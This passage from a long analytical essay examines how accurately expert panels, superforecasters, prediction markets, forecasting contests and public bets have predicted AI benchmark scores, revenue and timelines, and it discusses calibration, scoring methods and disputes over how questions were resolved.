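Both groups expected far too much progress on climate. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. I am therefore reluctant to read the AI result as proof that the experts understood AI better. They may have expected more progress in whatever field they studied, and been more accurate on AI because AI progressed quickly.

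Both groups easily beat the college graduates, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters did worse than two rules that take no expertise, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that always predicts "no change" has a built-in advantage on an unlikely event until the event happens. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance over two years and nothing happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0025 and the rule's is a perfect 0. The forecaster may still have been closer to the true probability, but two years without the disaster can't show which estimate was better. If the disaster did happen, the rule would score 1, the worst possible.

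This doesn't fully excuse the forecasters, because they also lost to the trend on slow-moving quantities, where there was a real number to predict. For AI, though, predicting no change and extending the trend would have given very different answers. Benchmark scores had been rising, so "no change" would have been a very poor forecast. The Institute's comparison covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show how extending the trend would have done on the AI questions alone.

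The median of the whole group was more accurate than its individual members by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. However, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" forecast, and it did not beat the trend forecast.

A simple model shows what combining forecasts can and can't fix. Suppose every forecaster shares an error $b$ and also has an individual error, independent of everyone else's, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an expected squared error of

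$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding people to a panel shrinks the effect of their individual errors on the average forecast towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the error they share. The median behaves in much the same way. A crowd therefore corrects well for careless or idiosyncratic forecasts, but not for a belief that nearly everyone holds, such as the 2022 belief that language models were years away from good scores on MATH.

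### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The organisers had hoped to use the early questions to judge whose forecasts to trust on the later ones. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. If the most accurate forecasters on the 38 questions had clearly favoured one group's estimates, that would have been useful evidence.

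The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason may be that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to the early questions. A commenter on the 2023 announcement quotes a passage from the tournament report describing "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people predict the same benchmark score for 2024 but disagree about 2100, we can't use the 2024 score to judge whom to believe. The organisers would have needed short-run questions on which the two groups gave different answers.

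The other measure, skill at predicting other participants' forecasts, did correlate with views on risk, with better predictors giving lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may reflect better judgment, or people with typical opinions may find it easier to guess what others think. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the measure experimental.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the answer format. A commenter on the announcement pointed to a survey of the public, described in the full tournament report, in which the estimated risk of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when people answered in odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute guessed in reply that the effect would be weaker among the tournament's forecasters, who had thought about the topics before or were used to probabilities.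 That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would be larger than the sixfold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

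### A monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks five or six questions about AI roughly every month. Its first three survey waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

LEAP improves on the surveys of conference authors by returning to the same people and giving prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. Its participants also spend much more time on each survey, with a median of 44 minutes for experts and 90 for superforecasters, though the superforecasters earn half as much ($1,000 a year against $2,000).

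The panel had the usual trouble getting busy people to answer. Of about 4,000 experts in the sampling frame, 280 (7%) completed a survey, which is about half the response rate of the 2023 survey of conference authors. Employees of the leading AI labs were 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, while people with ties to effective altruism were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences and say that their results barely changed.

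To forecast a quantity, panelists usually give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This lets the Institute separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement among people, both of which a single median would hide. Each accounts for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. The experts disagree enough that the phrase "what experts think" can be misleading. For example, a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

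### A prediction about a vote

The Institute can look up the answers to most questions, but a few broad ones will have no agreed data, so the panel itself will supply the answer. The best-known example uses three scenarios for 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

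The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The white paper, released in November 2025, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about AI forecasts, explains the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting it.

The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that someone gives to rapid progress. Let $a$ be the share of panelists who they think would vote "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and $b$ the share who would vote that way if it were not. The Institute scores the answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share:

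$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

In an example adapted from titotal, $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20%, since a few enthusiasts will call any progress rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then answer 36%. Under the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

The experts may not have meant 4%. The question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages, and many panelists probably gave their own probability without noticing what the Institute had asked. At least one superforecaster later said he had done this. The average therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

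The Institute corrected the report within a month. It now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the design by arguing that researchers can't reward accuracy on a question that nobody can score, and that asking about the group separates a stubborn person's opinion from what the evidence will persuade others to say. He added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that this was one question out of 18 and proposes asking people for their own probability as well as a question about the vote, which can be scored. This seems clearly better to me, since it would have added one line to the survey.

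The votes will also be hard to interpret because no scenario fits well. A commenter on titotal's post complained that even the "slow" scenario has household robots that load and unload a dishwasher, which forecasters on the Metaculus platform did not expect until 2032. In mathematics, AI has already gone well past the slow scenario. In 2030, panelists will have to decide how to weigh a lack of household robots against progress in mathematics.

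A smaller dispute arose over a later wave, in which the Institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complained that the Institute's blog post made them sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment's business is supplying superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, in both disputes the short version of a result left out a qualification that the long version included.

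### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

Some of the panel's questions came due at the end of 2025, but the clearest evidence about its accuracy so far comes from forecasts for later dates that AI has already exceeded.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

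The score is uncertain because, as a reader pointed out, it came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 is about 12% to 62%, so a second set of problems could easily produce a much lower score.

The Institute asked forecasters for the highest score reached, so a lucky result counts permanently, even if later scores are lower. Forecasters should allow for this, especially with a small benchmark that many companies attempt, but the median expert seems to have expected little more than one extra problem solved in a year.

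The panel underestimated progress in mathematics by even more. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. In the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% by the end of 2030. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% by 2030. By Todd's count, models had reached 94% by September 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the answers on the Millennium Prize Problems between August 18 and September 15, 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance of success by 2040, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. As a yes-or-no forecast, 60% gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, which does not reflect that the event came 14 years before the deadline. Converted to a constant yearly chance until 2040, the 60% implies only about a 7% chance of success by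 November 2026. If the experts expected the chance to grow over time, as they may well have, their implied figure was lower still.

The time horizon result came fastest. When the panel's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was about 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Another doubling by December would put the longest time horizon above six hours.

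The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert gave an eight-hour horizon by 2030 about a 50% chance. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means one doubling about every three years, right after a doubling that took less than three weeks to appear. There can be good reasons to expect a trend to slow, but these forecasts required a very sharp slowdown, and extending the trend had beaten the tournament's forecasters.

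All of these misses are in the same direction, partly because of the censoring that also affected the survey milestones. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too low at any time, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. Other forecasts, such as 20% of US ride-hailing trips being in self-driving vehicles by 2030, may still turn out too high. The size of the misses is more informative than their direction, because AI took only weeks or a little over a year to reach levels that the median expert had placed about five years away.

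### How far the panel moved

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first, which asked where AI would stand in 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are a 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9, and the rise of humans is a 10. Panelists assigned a probability to each level. The figures below are average expected levels among people who answered both times.

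| Group | Wave 1, summer 2025 | Wave 8, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than one. The average increase therefore hides a lot of movement in both directions. The shift is clearer in the level each person considered most likely. Among experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

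The same wave asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This question is better built because it asks for the probability of a clear event, which avoids the confusion over the 2030 scenarios. Resolving it will require the Institute to poll a panel, but it planned to run the monthly surveys only into 2028.

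Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), and interpolating between their published dates puts their 50% year at about 2057.

The superforecasters predicted slower AI progress than the experts did in 2022, and slightly slower progress in the panel's first three waves. By the spring of 2026, they expected both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon sooner than the experts did. They expected the eight-hour time horizon in 2028, two years before the experts' date.

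## Year-ahead forecasting contests

Year-ahead contests avoid the censoring that affects LEAP's forecasts for 2030, because every question comes due within about twelve months and errors can show up in either direction. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began running them for AI in 2021. The website AI Digest started a larger one in late 2024.

### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

Steinhardt's group paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate probabilities. In August 2021, 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used. The other two tested whether a system could recognise what happens in a short video and classify small images altered to fool it.

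| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If misses were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of four only about 5% of the time, but the MATH and MMLU misses are not fully independent.

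The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google released on the day the question closed. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the 2022 miss was therefore partly an accident of timing, but its direction was not, because the same forecasters' predictions for later years were also too low. They predicted 21% for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%, and 52% for June 2025, by which time models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the test. Steinhardt had thought the 52% forecast looked aggressive.

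Steinhardt considered several possible explanations for the forecasters' errors. The prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question and year, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, an entrant who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought a freer interface might have saved his MMLU forecast, but that 50.3% on MATH would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast using a tool without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

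In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, compared them with forecasts from Metaculus and Hypermind. The MATH result of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result of 86.4%, from GPT-4, was at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecast was far too low for the second year running. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his forecasts, and he pointed out that simply combining two existing methods would give 74.2%. They had another month to adjust, but the result still fell far outside their range.

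Two questions are too few to rank forecasters, and Steinhardt was comparing himself with his rivals. But he also graded his reasoning. He had listed in advance where the gains would come from, and most of those gains arrived. He had forgotten that companies train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

In the comments on his post, readers raised two problems that affect any contest of this kind. The first was inside information. One entrant had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did, but a less scrupulous entrant could have used that knowledge to appear skilled at forecasting. The second was whether a model may run code. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool for writing and running code, almost 15 points above the figure Steinhardt had used. One reader said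 the rules had excluded calculators since early 2022, but the exclusion was in a comment under one Metaculus question, and another reader could not find it in the text of a related one.

### 421 entries for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its survey with members of the AI Futures Project. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and all eleven questions were optional. Five were about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one about revenue and one about public concern.

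The organisers recruited through X, their mailing list and their own networks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that some well-known AI researchers shared their entries, which probably brought in some of their followers, so the 421 participants were not a random sample of the field. According to the research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, above 10%.

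Half of the AI Digest respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI reports these results using the definition from Grace's surveys, which covers every task, but the AI Digest question covered only cognitive tasks. This makes the 2030 median look somewhat more extreme than it is compared with the conference authors' 2047, though most of the gap is presumably real.

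For each quantity, respondents gave a median and, optionally, an 80% range. The organisers used the median of those medians as the group's forecast. They also ranked individuals on a leaderboard. Scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a typical entrant scored close to zero.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
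| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises cybersecurity risk to Medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to High | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
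| OpenAI raises persuasion risk to High | Medium | 40% chance | Category removed |
| OpenAI raises model autonomy risk to Medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

"After o3" refers to OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open.

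A "no change" forecast would have done far worse than the group on benchmarks but better on public concern. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on everything else, and suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from outside benchmarks. That is likely true, but some of the data they did have was wrong.

### Bad starting figures

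Respondents needed to know each quantity's current value to forecast it. For Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and revenue, many of them started from a misleading figure, and in each case the group erred in the direction that figure would have pushed it.

The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%. The organisers later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct score, they would have forecast 72% instead of 62%, so the outdated score accounts for about half of the 20-point miss. To explain the rest, Epoch AI read the few dozen rationales that respondents wrote. Some respondents argued from how hard the tasks seemed and did not extend the trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high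 score. Planned Obsolescence notes that the company had reproduced 39 of the 40 tasks and that its Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of them.

The group's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Respondents argued that coding suits models trained to reason at length, that companies optimise for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly from around 70% until they flatten near the top. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. Part of the explanation may be that many respondents started from 72%, OpenAI's figure for o3, which was the best of five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues accept only single attempts, because a working engineer can't check a fix against the hidden tests. Under the organisers' rules, the best score that December was 62%, and it was still 70% in May.

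The median forecast of 88% was also close to the highest possible score. When Epoch AI pooled the results of all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. To reach 88%, a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of those models had solved between them.

The 40% median for FrontierMath looks like the group's best result because it combined two sets of forecasts whose errors offset each other. People who answered before o3 had a median about 30 points below the outcome, and o3 had already passed that median by the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards had a median about ten points too high. The combined median was almost exactly right, but a different ratio of early to late entries would have changed it. The later group also started from a figure that was a little high, because OpenAI reported 24% for o3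 from its own tests, while the survey settled the question with Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was about 19%.

The other two benchmark results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. Some respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible given the ceilings in the survey's notes. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores from the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable. The OSWorld result also rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, which increased the forecast error from six points to thirteen.

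### Half the revenue

The group's revenue forecast was too low by almost a factor of two. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion combined an August 2024 number for OpenAI with end-of-year numbers for the two smaller companies. Epoch AI now puts the December total at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which would have given roughly $22 billion from the corrected baseline. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for up to 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8 times.

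Another suspicion was that people had misread "annualized revenue" as the total for the year, which is lower when revenue is rising. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full-year total, and the rest were too vague to tell. Lifland points out that misreading the term would hardly matter, because anyone who multiplied the survey's annualized figure by a growth rate would still get an annualized answer. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third overall, had misread the question this way and forecast $17 billion.

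Respondents could have done much better by using the survey's own background notes to extrapolate each company's revenue separately. OpenAI's grew from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and the same growth rate gives about $18 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's grew from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, and the same rate gives about $6 billion a year later. The two add up to almost $25 billion. Combined revenue grows faster than its past average because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Even this forecast would have been too low, since Anthropic kept growing about tenfold a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that this trend had continued into the $10 billion range.

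By contrast, the group overestimated public concern. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and the forecasters expected the share of answers about computers and technology to quadruple. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses or fears about AI safety to gain wide public attention during the year. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters gave the exact figure little thought and chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. It also admits that the result fits a common complaint that technologists overestimate how much other people think about their technology.

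The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive at the pace expected by people who think AGI is near, but more useful at the pace expected by people who think it is far off. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. That seems a serious exception, because what customers pay is the survey's most direct measure of usefulness.

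### OpenAI's risk levels

The four risk questions were about what OpenAI would report about its models under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities. Forecasters had to predict both the models and how OpenAI would report on them. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework's four categories with three and dropped persuasion.

By May, the cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved as yes because of models released before the change. Binksmith and colleagues announced that month that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would resolve as ambiguous because the new framework tracked that risk differently, but it eventually resolved as yes. The old definition of High covered models that give people with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a threat, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2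 seems to have met that definition.

The median forecaster had given this only a 30% chance. Based on the respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks they focused on the other route to High, helping an expert develop a truly novel threat, which they rightly expected to be hard. They underrated how much models could help non-experts.

The group's score depends heavily on the decision to count the third question as settled. The median probabilities have a Brier score of 0.14 on cybersecurity and autonomy alone. Including the third question raises the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

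### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 mostly forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the five benchmark questions, the early group's mean score was −0.014 and the late group's was +0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, the results would naively suggest that AI is on track for 2030. The word "naively" is needed because people who expected HLMI later did equally well on the same questions, so the results fit their dates just as well.

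A forecaster can also expect both rapid progress on benchmarks and a long wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is how well high benchmark scores reflect the ability to do real work. Another year of scores won't settle this, even if one of them predicts the scores better.

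### A resolver with an entry

Lifland chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, and he had also made forecasts. He had committed in advance to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, so he could not gain public credit from his rulings, but colleagues at the AI Futures Project who entered under their own names could. Among them, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

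The rulings left room for judgment. The risk question went from ambiguous to yes, and the resolver also had to estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI after it bought the social network X, and to accept a RE-Bench score based on five of seven tasks. The OSWorld revision and the change on the risk question both moved toward faster progress, which the AI Futures Project tends to expect.

There is no sign that this was deliberate, and some evidence against it. Relative to other entrants, Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, in both cases because they expected too much progress. The organisers also published their reasoning for each outcome. Still, anonymity protects only against self-promotion. A contest with a few disputed questions could publish the leaderboard under each possible ruling to show whether the disputes change anyone's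 place.

### How wide a range should be

About a third of the entrants gave usable 80% ranges on any given question. Epoch AI counted how many of them contained the outcome.

| Question | Usable 80% ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
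| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across all seven questions, 77% of the 906 ranges contained the actual outcome. That is close to the expected 80% and far better than the people in McKenzie and colleagues' review, whose 90% ranges contained the truth about half the time. But with only seven outcomes, the pooled figure could be much lower in another year with two or three surprises like revenue, which nearly half of the entrants' ranges missed. Entrants who gave a range were probably also more careful than those who didn't. The OSWorld share may be out of date if Epoch AI calculated it before the result was revised.

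Other groups have done much worse. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* checked how often the outcomes of 16 numeric questions fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the crowd's forecast. About eight should have, but only two did. Both were about how many papers researchers would publish on some topic in a year, a quantity that usually follows its trend. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would get two or fewer about once in 500 tries.

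Steinhardt found the same fault in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament before its questions came due. In August 2023 he compared the participants' 95th percentiles for 2024 with the Metaculus forecasts of the time, which drew on almost a year of extra information. A result should have about a 5% chance of exceeding a 95th percentile. Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' figure and a 25% chance that it would exceed the superforecasters'. For MMLU the chances were 30% and 50%.

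The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and Steinhardt's was 80.7%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% against their 95%, a meaningful difference given that Metaculus put only a 7% chance on a score above his. He credits practice, since most novices make their 95% ranges too narrow. In the tournament's first stage, before most of the superforecasters had taken Minerva into account, their 95th percentile was much lower, at 55%, only five points above the score Minerva had already reached.

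In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains that people hold confident opinions about AI that are too vague to be proved wrong. In response, he wrote a survey of about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. AI systems may use any tools but cannot have human help. Each respondent gets a permanent link to their answers and can ask for an email every January from 2026 to 2030 showing how accurate their predictions have been so far.

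Fifteen 90% ranges can reveal whether a forecaster is severely overconfident. If the forecaster is well calibrated, ten or fewer of the ranges will contain the answer only about 1% of the time, compared with about 94% of the time if each range has just a 50% chance of containing it. Both figures assume the questions are independent.

Carlini followed his own advice in a later essay, *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, which argued for very wide error bars. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as ready for either of two futures: one in which language models outdo human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, and one in which, after five years, they are only cheaper and somewhat better. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, but it is also hard to plan around. The survey's questions are narrower, and he couldn't show any skill if he answered all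 of them with such wide ranges.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the contest again and closed entries on January 25, 2026. The questions cover benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up work on AI). They resolve at the end of December.

One question is what the year's highest score will be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single number and so should be less exposed to the oddities of any one test. The top score in January was 154 and had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so the trend pointed to about 170. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have been betting on the same question under the same rules. Their odds implied a median of about 172 in an early snapshot of *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* and about 174 in a later one,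 with an 8% chance of 185 or more. The survey's entrants may have expected something different.

Like the 2025 rules, the new ones limit how an AI system may reach its score. It may not spend more on computing power than a human would be paid for the same work. To set this limit, the resolver ranks the problems by what it would cost to have a person solve them and counts up from the cheapest until reaching the share the AI solved. The cost of the last problem counted is the allowance for each problem the AI failed. The rules also generally ban picking the best of several graded attempts where humans could not do the same. If Epoch AI changes how it calculates the index, the resolver may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous. Lifland again has the final say, including on whether to count a model that came out in 2026 but was tested later.

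Several of the quantities have already moved a long way:

- Revenue was $30.4 billion in December 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. Todd counts $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Cotra's forecast for all three in December, made in January, was $110 billion.
- At the start of the year, Planned Obsolescence estimated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems. If that relationship has held and Todd's September figure of 94% covers the same problems, the index has probably passed its trend.
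- METR's longest time horizon at a 50% success rate was 4 hours 49 minutes in January. Cotra forecast 24 hours for December, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that this looked clearly too low by early March.

Forecasts of uplift will be harder to settle because the plausible range around METR's November estimate for Anthropic includes both modest and large speed-ups.

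The survey measures public opinion with a YouGov poll, taking the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and subtracting the share who think the opposite. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* imply a median of about −14 points and roughly an 85% chance of a negative figure. The choice of poll matters, since David Shor's polling in late 2025 found optimists ahead by 4.4 points. Later evidence supports the traders' forecast. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive answers in every one.

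## Public bets on AI progress

Lifland settled AI Digest's contest and also had an entry in it, and the other entrants had little reason to dispute a single ruling. The opponent in a public bet has more reason to, because both sides agree to written terms and then have money or pride at stake in the grade. The stakes also give some indication of how confident each side is. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up Long Bets in 2002 to record such wagers, for decades if necessary. Wired, where Kelly was editor at large, complained at the time that people tend to remember only the few predictions that come true.

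### Odds of ten to one

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

To turn these odds into a probability, find the point at which a bettor expects to come out even. If Brundage thinks AI will succeed with probability $p$, he breaks even when

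$$p \times 2{,}000 = (1-p) \times 20{,}000$$

which gives $p$ = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Brundage should accept only if he thinks the chance is higher than that, and Marcus should accept at any lower figure, whether 90% or 1%. The odds therefore tell us a lot about Brundage and almost nothing about Marcus, and the two men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They also pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Being wrong at 91% is cheaper than it looks.

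The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, so AI must do at least one of these for him to win, even if it does the other seven. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance on each to have a 91% chance of doing at least eight.

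Outside forecasters favored Marcus. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they put his chance of winning at 83% in an early snapshot with 54 forecasts. At those odds, a fair bet would have required Marcus to stake almost $5 for each dollar Brundage staked, but Brundage staked $10 for each dollar of Marcus's.

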